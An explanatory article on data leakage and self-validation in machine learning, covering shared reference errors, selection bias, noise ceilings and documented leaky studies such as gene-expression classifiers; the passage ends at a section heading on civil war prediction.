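# Data leakage in self-validation: how a test that shares a system's errors reports success the system has not earned

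## What a validation has to supply, and how leakage defeats it

In statistics and machine learning, data leakage means building or testing a system with information that would not be available when the system is really used. It usually makes the test score higher than the system deserves. Suppose a pupil sits a history exam and then marks it with an answer key copied from the pupil's own notes. The notes give the wrong year for a treaty, so the pupil writes that year, finds it in the key, and awards the mark. Careless slips still lose marks because they differ from the key. But every mistake that came from the notes is marked correct, and the final mark is too high by the marks awarded for those mistakes.

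Validation means checking how well a system does what its makers claim by comparing its outputs with a reference, such as an answer key, a set of labels, a laboratory measurement or another program's output. The ground truth is the set of correct answers, whether or not anyone has them. For the treaty, it is the year the parties actually signed. An error is a departure from the ground truth, but a validation can only count departures from the reference. If the reference is wrong and the system is right, the validation counts an error the system did not make. If both are wrong in the same way, they make a shared error, which the comparison does not reveal. So a validation needs a reference that can differ from the system's output where the system is wrong.

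The usual way to get such a test for a prediction model is to hold back some data. The model takes known facts about a case, its features, and guesses an unknown one, the target. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) describes training as the process in which the model adjusts its internal parameters to reduce its errors on the training data, a set of examples with answers attached. A score on those same examples means little, since a model can do well on them by memorising them. Modellers therefore keep a held-out test set, which they use only to measure the model and not to build it. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) states the requirement behind this separation, which is that the information used to construct a model must not improperly depend on the examples that will measure it.

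### The definition of leakage

Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich gave leakage its standard formulation in *Leakage in data mining* (2011), which they expanded for a journal the next year with Ori Stitelman. They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Their accompanying rule is that a model may learn only from what will be legitimately available at the moment of prediction. The remedy in the 2012 version is to manage the data according to this rule and then keep learning and predicting apart, a "learn-predict separation".

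For forecasts, "legitimately" has an exact meaning. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report by a team that included two of the same authors, uses x for the data about a case and y for the outcome. Someone makes the prediction at time t(x), and the outcome settles later, at t(x) + Δt. A set of n training examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), is free of leakage if every value in each xᵢ dates from that example's observation time t(xᵢ) and nothing that happened afterwards, including yᵢ itself, has altered it.

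This is often hard to satisfy because organisations keep updating their databases. Rosset and colleagues wanted to predict which companies would buy IBM products, using what IBM knew about each company up to a fixed date such as the end of 2006. Adding text from the companies' websites seemed to help a great deal. But the team could get only the current versions of the websites, and a company that had bought IBM's Websphere software often mentioned Websphere on its site. The model would have used the word to predict the purchase, even though the word was probably there because of the purchase. The team deleted the obvious product names by hand and conceded that subtler traces might remain. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, describes a more troubling commercial case, in which the health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for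 predicting sepsis that used antibiotics as one of its features. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, so a prescription can mean that somebody has already noticed the illness.

In these cases the feature is illegitimate, but a training example can be illegitimate too. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, credits Kaufman and colleagues with this distinction. Many practitioners think only of illegitimate examples. Engineers who build vision systems for cars, interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), mostly described leakage as having the same or very similar data in the training and evaluation sets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) has a similar focus and separates "hard" leakage, where identical images appear in both sets, from "soft" leakage, where the images are nearly identical. For public benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare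 AI models, leakage is commonly called contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers are in the data a model trained on or can look up.

### Self-validation and unearned success

The pupil's case fits this definition awkwardly, since nobody copied the exam into the notes. It fits the wider term self-validation, which means validation in which the system, or something that shaped it, also produced, selected or influenced the evidence of its success. The pupil learned from the same notes that supplied the answer key.

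Self-validation has some value, since the pupil does catch some slips. Leakage matters to the extent that it produces unearned success, which is the part of a reported score that does not come from being right about the ground truth. The relevant ground truth is that of the cases the claim is about, which are usually future cases and not the ones in the test. Leakage can be present while the unearned part is close to zero, and much recent work measures which leaks matter.

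### How a test comes to share a system's errors

One form of leakage passes information from the evaluation to the system. When the training data contains copies of test cases, or a feature contains information about the answer, the system returns the reference's answer without working it out. It learns the reference's mistakes in the same way, so a model that has memorised a wrong label is marked correct for repeating it.

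Sharma measured several versions of this route by running each faulty procedure and a clean one on the same data, making 600 paired comparisons across eight datasets and three types of model. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On a 100-point scale, guessing scores 50. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised AUC by 1.5 points on average.

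The most instructive test used a feature that was pure noise, so any gain from it was unearned. Sharma assigned each case to a random category, then replaced each category with the average outcome of its members, a common technique known as target encoding. The faulty version computed those averages before setting the test cases aside, so in a category with c members, a test case's own answer made up roughly 1/c of the number given to the model. The feature raised the score by 2.4 points on average. In a separate run with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the gain was 5.9 points when categories had about two members and 0.6 points when they had fifty.

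By contrast, computing the scale of the features or filling in missing values from the whole dataset made almost no difference (changes of −0.01 and −0.11 points). That result comes from only eight datasets, but Roth found the same across 2,047, where leaks of this sort, which textbooks feature prominently, changed AUC by half a point at most. Both studies used fairly simple models on tabular data, so the effects may differ in size for images or text.

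Information can also travel the other way, from the system to the reference, as it does with the pupil. If a kitchen scale reads 10% too heavy and its owner checks it against bags of flour labelled using the same scale, it will pass. The reference may take the error directly from the system's output, as the flour labels do, or both may get it from a common cause, as when a factory calibrates two scales against the same faulty weight. In AI, a judge model (a model that grades other models' outputs or its own) can share an error through a common cause if it learned a false belief from the same texts as the model it grades.

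Holding out data does not protect against this problem, because the labels can be wrong wherever the system is wrong even if the test set is entirely new to the system and an auditor finds no overlap with the training data. The standard definition of leakage does not clearly cover this case, since it concerns what a model learns from. But the reference does contain something that will be missing in real use, namely labels that repeat the system's errors. The correct answers in real use do not depend on the system's errors, just as the weight of the next bag of flour does not depend on what the scale showed last week.

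The remaining route is selection on the score, which means trying several versions, keeping the one that scores best on a test, and reporting that same score. This can inflate the score even if no version has had access to the test data, because any finite test set exposes some versions' weak spots more than others', and the winner scores best partly because the set happens to miss its errors. Roth trained the same model ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that initialize the random steps in training, and kept the best result. This added 4.5 points of AUC on average and raised the score on 92% of datasets. Choosing between different model configurations by their test results added 4.0 points. The gain from picking seeds had vanished by 5,000 rows of data, but some of the gain from picking configurations persisted even at 100,000, which Roth attributes to real differences in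 quality between the algorithms.

Apicella and colleagues object to calling this leakage. They argue that no knowledge passes from the test data to the training stage, and that the evaluation is biased because it makes many comparisons on the same data, a familiar statistical problem with its own name. They are right about each version on its own. Their argument is less convincing for the whole procedure, because choosing a winner is part of building the system, and that choice was based on the test data. Roth takes this second view, citing work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues on the repeated use of held-out data. Under either label, the reported score is too high because, as with the pupil's score, the evidence was not independent of what it was used to support.

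### Overfitting, changed data and cheating

Leakage is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training data and does badly on new data. A held-out test exposes overfitting but misses leakage, because the test data have the same fault as the training data. Claudia Perlich, who co-wrote the standard definition of leakage, made this point in an interview on Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*. The breast-cancer task of the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition that Perlich's team won, illustrates it.

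The organisers supplied features computed from the mammograms of 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. The patients' ID numbers should have predicted nothing, but Rosset and colleagues found malignancies in 36% of the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 1% of the 414 with IDs between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% of the 1,044 with IDs above four million. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more positive cases. The pattern also held in the test data, so a model that relied on it had learned a real regularity in how the organisers put the dataset together and was not overfitting. Deleting the ID column might not have been enough. Perlich suspects that the image features also revealed a patient's source, because grey levels differed between imaging machines.

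The two faults can still make each other worse. In Sharma's experiment with copied test cases, random forests, which are flexible enough to isolate very specific cases, gained 2.6 points, while logistic regression gained only 0.7.

A change in the data between test and use is a separate problem from leakage. If a shop's sales model passes a fair test and customers' habits then shift, the score was right at the time but is now out of date, whereas a leaky score was already too high on the day of the test. The distinction is less clear when the test data never resembled the intended use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) counts this as leakage, while Apicella and colleagues count it as a biased evaluation in which nothing has leaked.

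The data alone cannot settle whether a feature like the patient ID is legitimate, because the answer also depends on what the makers claim the model will do. If the ID ranges had marked regions where cancer is more common, and the model were meant for patients from those regions, Rosset and colleagues would accept the feature as legitimate. If patients landed in a range because they had cancer, as seems to have happened, the feature breaks the rule about time.

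Randomly splitting records can also leak information across time. It puts cases from the same period in both the training and test sets, although a model in use never has examples from the future. Roth found that this added an average of 2.3 points to test scores in datasets that drifted over time and almost nothing in those that did not. The usual random test cannot reveal this inflation, because random splitting removes the time difference between training and test data.

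Cheating has to be deliberate. In a 2011 social-network contest, one team matched the anonymous data to public profiles to recover information that the organisers had hidden. Perlich considers this closer to cheating than to leakage, because the people who do it know what they are doing. Perlich's own team also knew what it was doing when it fed patient IDs to its cancer model. The competition's rules allowed this, though some rivals probably thought it unfair.

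Most leakage involves no such knowledge. In another 2008 contest that the team won, run by the operations-research society INFORMS, the task was to find cases of pneumonia in hospital records. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes because they would have revealed the answer. This left patients who had only pneumonia with records that were marked as medical but listed no condition, and in the test data every such record was a positive case. The team estimated that this trace alone gave an AUC of 84 points, more than the runner-up's entry achieved. A modeller could use the trace by accident. The team's logistic regression scored 80 on held-out data when it treated the number of listed conditions as an ordinary quantity, and 88 when it treated the number as a set of categories, so that "none" could have its own weight.

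## How shared error changes a score

The kitchen scale and its mislabelled flour are an extreme case, because the reference repeats all of the system's error and the check finds nothing. Most references repeat only part of the error and add mistakes of their own. The repeated part raises the score and the added mistakes lower it, so the score can end up too high or too low.

### Numerical predictions

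Let t be the true value of some quantity, say the temperature at noon. A system predicts t + a, where a is its error, and the reference gives t + b, where b is the reference's error. The validation compares these two numbers, so the error it measures is a − b. Squaring that difference and averaging over many cases gives

mean of (a − b)² = mean of a² + mean of b² − 2 × (mean of a × b)

The first term on the right is the system's true squared error, which the tester wants to know. The second is the reference's own squared error. The third depends on whether the system and the reference err in the same direction, since a × b is positive when both are too high or both too low. If their errors are unrelated and average zero, the third term is zero and the system looks worse than it is. The system looks better than it is when twice the mean product exceeds the reference's squared error.

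Suppose both errors average zero, with a spread (standard deviation) of 3 degrees for the system and 2 for the reference. The mean product of the two errors is then 6 times their correlation. With a correlation of 0, the measured squared error is 9 + 4 = 13, or an error of about 3.6 degrees. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 13 − 2 × 4.8 = 3.4, or about 1.8 degrees. The system's true error is 3 degrees in both cases.

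The break-even correlation here is only one third (the reference's spread divided by twice the system's). A more accurate reference lowers the break-even point, but it also limits the distortion, because the measured error can't differ from the true one by more than the reference's spread. In this example the measured error must lie between 1 and 5 degrees, which is still wide enough to reverse a ranking. A rival system with a spread of 2.5 degrees and errors independent of the reference's would have a measured error of about 3.2 degrees, so it would rank below the less accurate system, whose measured error is 1.8 degrees.

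Correlation does not measure constant error, which must therefore be considered separately. If the system and the reference both always read 5 degrees too high, the first two terms each rise by 25 and the third subtracts 50. The shared offset cancels out of the measurement completely, even if the remaining errors are uncorrelated.

Feng, Toth and Peña (2017), in *Spatially extended estimates of analysis and short-range forecast error variances*, apply the same decomposition to weather forecasts. They point out that the sizes of the forecast's and the reference's errors and the correlation between them are all unknown, while the comparison gives only one number. To estimate them, they have to add assumptions about how forecast errors grow and how quickly the correlation fades.

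### Right-or-wrong answers

When answers are simply right or wrong, the measured score is the share of questions on which system and reference agree. That includes the questions both get right and those on which both give the same wrong answer. The true score also includes the questions both get right, but adds those on which the system is right and the reference wrong. Subtracting the true score from the measured one gives

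inflation = share with the same wrong answer − share where the system is right and the reference wrong

Suppose a test has four choices per question, a model is right 70% of the time, and a reference is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% of questions, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those. In the second column below, both are wrong on 18% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 90% of those, as might happen if they had learned the same misconceptions.

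| Share of questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 68% |
| Model right, reference wrong | 14% | 2% |
| Model wrong, reference right | 24% | 12% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2% | 16.2% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4% | 1.8% |
| **True score** | 70% | 70% |
| **Measured score** | 58% | 84.2% |

The same model loses 12 points in one column and gains 14.2 in the other.

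Here too, shared errors inflate the score only past a break-even point. Let e be the reference's error rate, w the share of questions both get wrong, and g the fraction of those on which they give the same wrong answer. The inflation is (1 + g)w − e. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so g is 1 and the score is too high when the system also errs on more than half of the questions the reference gets wrong. With four choices and only chance agreement between wrong answers, g is 1/3 and the threshold rises to three quarters.

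A system much better than its reference therefore cannot look better than it is, because it makes too few errors to share. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, give the example of a filter that misjudges 0.5% of emails, tested against labels of which 6% are wrong. Its measured error is between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how many of its errors coincide with errors in the labels. A filter with a true error of 1% would have a measured error between 5% and 7%, so the test might rank the two filters in the wrong order.

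Their data also contain a natural case of shared error. Each of 80,476 emails had two labels from web volunteers and a careful label from the organisers of a spam-filtering competition. If the careful labels are right, one set of volunteer labels has 5,535 errors and the other 5,512. Independent errors would coincide on about 380 emails, but these coincide on 1,467, presumably because some emails confuse most people. That is still only 27% of either set's errors, and more than half would have to coincide for a check of one set against the other to understate the error rate. Such a check would instead find an error rate of 10.1%, higher than the true rate of 6.9%.

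Shared errors can also greatly inflate a score. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss and compared it with a reference in which 30% of the labels were wrong and the errors were correlated with the classifier's. The classifier achieved a relatively high Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure on which coin-tossing should score zero. If such a classifier shares all of the reference's errors, the formula above gives it an apparent accuracy of 50 + 60 − 30 = 80%.

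An imperfect reference can distort two measures of the same system by very different amounts. Sensitivity is the share of real positive cases that a test finds, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. In one of Foody's settings, a classifier's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the condition affects 10% of cases, and the reference mislabels 10% of each group independently of the classifier. The apparent specificity is 79%, almost unchanged, but the apparent sensitivity falls to 50% because half of the cases that the reference labels positive are really negative.

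*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which a new test's sensitivity appears higher than it is and its specificity appears lower. The reference test misses half of all typhoid cases but never raises a false alarm, and the new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. When the two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 84%.

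A tester who knows the reference's error rate, e, can correct the distortion if the errors are independent. With two possible answers and a measured error m, the true error is (m − e)/(1 − 2e). For example, a spam filter with a measured error of 6.44% against labels with 6% errors has a true error of 0.5%. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) calculates how many noisily labelled cases give as much information as one perfectly labelled case under this assumption, and finds that the number can be surprisingly low. Independent label noise therefore mostly means that the test needs more cases.

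Without independence, Lam and Stork could derive only upper and lower bounds on the true error. When there are two possible answers, the true error lies between |m − e| and m + e, so if the measured error is 6% and 6% of the labels are wrong, the true error could be as low as zero or as high as 12%. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI systems that read dental X-rays. If the labels come from people reading the same X-rays, it is impossible to tell from the results whether the reported sensitivity is too high or too low, because that depends on how the system handles the cases those people missed.

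### Why training error is optimistic

The numerical decomposition also explains why a model's error on its own training data is too low. During training the labels are the reference, and each label contains some noise. A model that fits the labels moves its predictions towards that noise, so its errors and the labels' errors become correlated. If someone collected fresh labels for the same inputs, their noise would be new and the shared term would be zero. The expected gap between the two squared errors, which statisticians call optimism, is therefore the third term of the decomposition. The statistician Bradley Efron gave it its general form in 1986:

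optimism = (2/n) × [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + Cov(y₂, ŷ₂) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)]

Here n is the number of training cases, yᵢ is the label of case i and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it. The covariance, Cov, measures how much yᵢ and ŷᵢ would move together if the label noise were redrawn and the model refitted. In *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) call each covariance a "self-influence" term because it reflects how strongly a label affects the prediction for its own case. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) explains that more complex fitting procedures allow more of this influence.

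For ordinary linear regression with p parameters and noise of variance σ², the sum simplifies to 2σ²p/n. With 50 points, 10 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the expected gap is 2 × 10/50 = 0.4. If the true relationship is linear, the training error averages 0.8 and the error on fresh labels averages 1.2. Noise in the fresh labels accounts for 1 of that 1.2, and the model's error accounts for the other 0.2. The gap grows if the inputs are new as well. For normally distributed inputs, Rosset and Tibshirani's formula gives a gap of about 0.46.

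The target-encoding leak that Sharma measured works in a similar way. If a prediction is the average of c labels, including the case's own, the covariance is σ²/c and the optimism is 2σ²/c. The optimism equals the whole noise variance when categories have two members and 4% of it when they have fifty, which fits the steep decline in Sharma's results.

Counting a finished model's parameters can badly understate how optimistic its training error is if the modeller found the model by searching. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares best subset selection, which tries combinations of variables and keeps the one that fits best, with the lasso, which drops variables by shrinking their coefficients. Even when both methods keep the same number of variables on average, the training error of best subset selection is generally far more optimistic. The search also uses the labels, and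 the final parameter count does not reflect that use.

### Selection on the score

A held-out test set removes the covariance between labels and predictions, but a search over models that uses the test scores can bring it back. Suppose 150 methods for a yes-or-no task are each right half of the time, and their scores on 1,000 questions are independent. Each score then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The largest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring method appears to be right about 54.2% of the time, about 4 points above its true accuracy.

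Both assumptions in this calculation, equal quality and independent scores, make the inflation larger. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that relaxes them. Let s be the spread of true quality among the candidates, e the spread of the luck that is particular to each candidate, and κ the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (2.65 for 150). The best candidate's score is then too high by

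κ × e²/√(s² + e²)

on average. Luck that all candidates share, such as an easy set of questions, raises every score equally and does not affect the choice. If true quality varied as much as luck in the example above, the winner would lead the average by 5.9 points, of which half would be real.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect with methods that researchers use. They took gene-activity data from a colon cancer study and a prostate cancer study and shuffled the patients' labels, so that the genes no longer held any information about the labels. Then they ran 124 variants of ten standard classification methods and recorded the lowest error rate. Over 20 shuffles, the median of these lowest rates was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data. Selection may not account for the whole difference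 from 50%, since a classifier can beat 50% by always guessing the larger group. But a researcher who reported only the best of the 124 results would have made a classifier look moderately successful when the data held nothing for it to predict from.

On large public benchmarks, the inflation can be much smaller than the simple calculation suggests. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. If all 173 models were equally good and independent, the leader's score would be about 5 points too high. They estimate that it is 0.9 points too high, and correcting for this lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The estimate is smaller because only 13 models were close enough to belong to the leading group, and because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so chance often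 raises or lowers their scores together.

The method draws smaller random samples from the existing tasks, ranks the models again on each sample, and records how much higher the winner scores on that sample than on the full set. It then scales that difference down to match the size of the full set. In a test that ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Inflation of even 0.9 points matters on SWE-bench Verified, where seven of the record's 13 increases in 2025 were smaller than that.

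### What more test data can fix

Selection bias shrinks as the test grows because luck averages out over more tasks. Xu and colleagues prove that, among models of equal ability, the bias falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Shared error does not shrink, because each new task brings the same chance of a shared mistake. The table applies this to the two examples above.

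| Test questions | Inflation from picking the best of 150 | Inflation from shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.2 points | 14.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.2 points | 14.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | 14.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 14.2 points |

With 100 questions, a tester could not easily tell the two problems apart. With 10,000, the second model's score of 84.2% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so a reader who doesn't know about the shared errors has good reason to trust it, even though it is wrong.

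Hu and Tang observed the decline in selection bias in an experiment where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, keeping each new version that scored better on a small set of questions. They compared the final scores with accuracy on 600 separate questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This decline is somewhat steeper than the square-root rule predicts. Real differences between candidates could explain that, because they have more influence on which candidate wins as luck diminishes. However, the loop also reused its questions, which the rule does not allow for.

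Adding more labellers helps only with the mistakes they make independently. In the temperature example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose a tester averaged many references that all shared the same part of the system's error but were otherwise independent. The independent errors would cancel, and the measured error would fall from 1.8 degrees to 1.4, further from the true 3. Alkhattab and Bokhary make a similar point about dental X-rays. If ten institutions label images by the same kind of reading, pooling their work makes the dataset larger without making it valid.

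Correcting for selection does not remove shared error either. The correction by Xu and colleagues estimates how a model would score on an unlimited supply of similar tasks graded the same way. If the grading accepts certain wrong answers, those answers still count as successes in the corrected score.

### The noise ceiling

A score can be high enough to show on its own that something is wrong. The noise ceiling is the highest score possible without leakage when a known share of the reference labels is wrong at random. If that share is 3%, a system that answers every question correctly will score 97%, because it will disagree with the wrong labels. A system can exceed the ceiling only by matching some of those wrong labels, and skill at the task does not help it do that.

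When a score exceeds the ceiling, the excess is the minimum share of questions on which the system and the reference give the same wrong answer. In the four-choice example, the reference is right 80% of the time, so a score of 84.2% means they share a wrong answer on at least 4.2% of questions. The actual share is 16.2%, so comparing the score with the ceiling reveals only about a quarter of the shared error. If the model had scored 79%, the comparison would have revealed none of it, which is why a score below the ceiling is not evidence that a test is sound.

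For numerical predictions, the limit is a minimum measured error. Even a perfect system would have a measured error of 2 degrees when compared with a reference whose errors have a spread of 2 degrees, so the 1.8 in the first example should have raised suspicion. With a correlation of 0.7, the measured error would have been 2.1, which looks possible but is far below the true 3. *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (2019) expresses the limit in terms of R², the share of the variation in the labels that a model accounts for. The highest R² to expect is about 1 minus the variance of the experimental noise divided by the variance of the labels. If the noise has a variance of 4 and the labels have a variance of 40, the limit is about 0.9.

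Adjusting a score for label errors requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong, which usually comes from a small check. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, combines two sources of labels. The labels are an estimated 99.3% accurate where the two sources agree (62.3% of the test set) and 93.5% accurate elsewhere. The weighted average gives a ceiling of 97.1%. But the estimate depends on 197 clips judged by one listener, and three of those judgments were wrong. Even if the clips were a simple random sample, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. That uncertainty hardly matters for the best model in the paper, which scores 86.13%, but it would matter a great deal for one that scored 98%.

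A score above the ceiling has several possible explanations. The system may have had access to the test labels, or it may have learned the labellers' habitual mistakes from other data they labelled, which would mean the label errors were not random. Luck can also lift a score slightly above the ceiling on a small test, particularly if the score is the best of many attempts. The ceiling itself may also be too low.

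That last possibility has caused a false alarm with a related limit, the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve given that similar cases sometimes have different answers. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes a way to estimate it and treats a test error below the estimate as a strong sign that a model has overfitted to the test set. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports that an image classifier, a Vision Transformer, had a test error below the estimate from that method. The paper concludes that the estimate was unreasonably high because the label probabilities used to compute it overstated how uncertain the answers were.

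## Prediction studies that used the test data too early

The selection effects described so far came from choosing among finished models. Researchers can also use the test labels earlier, when they decide which variables to include in a model, and the score can then be wrong by far more than a few points. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, second edition, 2009) demonstrates this with a simulation in which the variables are unrelated to the labels.

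### Choosing predictors before the test

They create 50 samples, 25 in each of two classes, and give each sample 5,000 predictors (features) drawn at random without regard to its class. Any classifier will therefore be wrong about half the time on new samples. They then follow a common procedure for genetic data, where measurements far outnumber patients. They first keep the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the class labels, then build a classifier from those 100 and estimate its error by cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the samples into groups called folds and holds out each fold in turn while the model trains on the rest. It is popular when data are scarce because every sample serves once as a test case. Over 50 runs of the simulation, the estimated error averaged 3%.

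The 100 selected predictors correlate with the labels only by chance. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random predictor and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so about 2% of the predictors, or 100 of the 5,000, will have a correlation above 0.33 or below −0.33. On each of these, the averages of the two classes are at least about 0.7 standard deviations apart. The distance between the class centres across all 100 predictors is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, which is at least √100 × 0.7 = 7 standard deviations. The classifier gives each held-out sample the label of the most similar training sample, and with the classes this far apart, that label is nearly always right.

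The classifier labels the held-out samples correctly because their labels were used in choosing the predictors. A fifty-first sample would have played no part in that choice, so the classifier would label it correctly only half the time.

The correct order puts the choice of predictors inside the cross-validation:

1. Divide the samples into folds.
2. Hold out one fold and choose the 100 best predictors using only the other samples.
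3. Train the classifier on those other samples.
4. Predict the labels of the held-out fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining fold and average the errors.

Each fold may produce a different list of predictors, which is fine because the test measures the whole procedure, including the choice of predictors. *Wrong CV* (2019), a blog post that re-ran the simulation both ways, gives an average error of 1.8% for the wrong order and 52.8% for the right one. The right order should give slightly more than 50%, because for any sample, 25 of the other 49 belong to the opposite class.

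The one exception Hastie and colleagues allow is screening predictors before cross-validation without using the labels, for example by keeping the 1,000 predictors that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that this is safe. In Sharma and Roth's measurements, label-free steps such as scaling the features changed scores very little. The exception therefore looks reasonable for ordinary tabular data, though it may not hold everywhere.

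### The same fault in gene-expression studies

Hastie and colleagues write that they have seen this blunder many times in leading journals. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, had already documented it in research that classified tissue by gene activity. They re-examined two datasets on which several teams had tested their methods. One covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissues), and the other covered 7,129 genes in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia.

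Xiong and colleagues and Guyon and colleagues both chose their genes using all the samples, including those that later served as test cases. Their results suggested that a few genes were enough to classify the samples accurately. Xiong and colleagues reported a three-gene rule with a cross-validated error of 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. Guyon and colleagues reported zero error on the leukaemia data with two genes. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the choice of genes inside each fold, they estimated errors of about 15% for the colon data and 5% for the leukaemia data.

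They also checked their corrected estimate against data not used to select genes. They split the colon samples into halves fifty times, each time choosing genes and training a classifier on one half and testing it on the other. The average error on the test half was at least 17.5% for any number of genes. Cross-validation that repeated the gene selection within each fold gave an estimate close to this error using only the training half.

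With all the samples available for training, the bias was 10 to 15 percentage points for the colon data but only 2 or 3 for the leukaemia data, where the two classes are easier to tell apart.

Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the colon labels 20 times, to remove any real link between the labels and the genes, and repeated the analysis. The faulty procedure gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, close to the 46% error expected from random guesses made in the same proportions as the real labels.

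The reference labels in the colon data were also a problem, because other researchers had doubted six of them. If all six are wrong, even a perfect classifier would have a measured error of 9.7%, so the published 6.5% would be beyond the noise ceiling. Ambroise and McLachlan considered their own 15% plausible partly for this reason. When they removed the six samples, their estimate of the selection bias fell almost to zero, but they warned against finding this reassuring, since any rule looks good once the hard cases are removed.

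### How many studies are affected

To find out how far such faults had spread, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, looked for papers in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. They found 22 such papers from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected studies. All 22 described leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan present the result as a lower bound, because each field has its own names for these errors and a systematic search was impractical. Most of the 22 reviews also covered only the studies' text, not their code, so they would have missed any leak that the text did not reveal.

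From these cases Kapoor and Narayanan drew up eight types of leakage:

| What goes wrong | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data mix | No test set | Reporting the score on the training data |
| | Joint pre-processing | Generating extra copies of rare cases before splitting the data, so that related copies land on both sides |
| | Joint feature selection | Choosing genes using all the samples |
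| | Duplicates | The same record in both sets |
| A feature gives the answer away | Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs |
| The test cases differ from the cases the claim is about | Temporal leakage | Training on data from after the test period |
| | Dependent cases | Using tissue images from one patient in both sets to support a claim about new patients |
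| | Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism |

They argue that science is more prone to these faults than prediction contests are. An outside organiser usually holds a contest's test data, whereas a scientist normally has the entire dataset from the start.

The count has since grown to 648 affected studies, drawn from 41 papers in 30 fields, according to a table on Kapoor and Narayanan's project website last updated in May 2024. Almost a quarter of these studies (156) come from a single review of prediction in law. Twenty of the 41 papers give the number of studies they examined, and their figures add up to 560 affected studies out of 1,014, or 55%. This is a poor estimate of the share across science as a whole, because people tend to write such reviews where they suspect problems, and the shares in individual papers range from 15% to 100%.

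The totals also depend on what counts as affected. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 studies in the first version of the survey, released in 2022. That total included all 62 studies in a review of models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans, while the website now lists 16 of the 62.

A leak also does not prove that a finding is false. The website makes this point and mentions that Narayanan has had several such failures in his own work. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024) measured how much different kinds of leakage matter. The study used models that predicted people's age, attention problems and reasoning scores from maps of their brain connections, and deliberately introduced five kinds of leakage into analyses of four datasets. Choosing features on all the data strongly inflated the results, as did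 letting the same person appear in both the training and test sets. The other kinds had minor effects, even when members of one family were on both sides of the split. The effects of leakage were worse in small datasets.

These results agree with the pattern in the gene studies, where researchers chose features using the test labels directly and had few samples. A list of 648 affected studies may therefore include some whose conclusions would still hold after correction. To find out which, someone has to fix the leak in each study and rerun the analysis.

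### Civil war prediction

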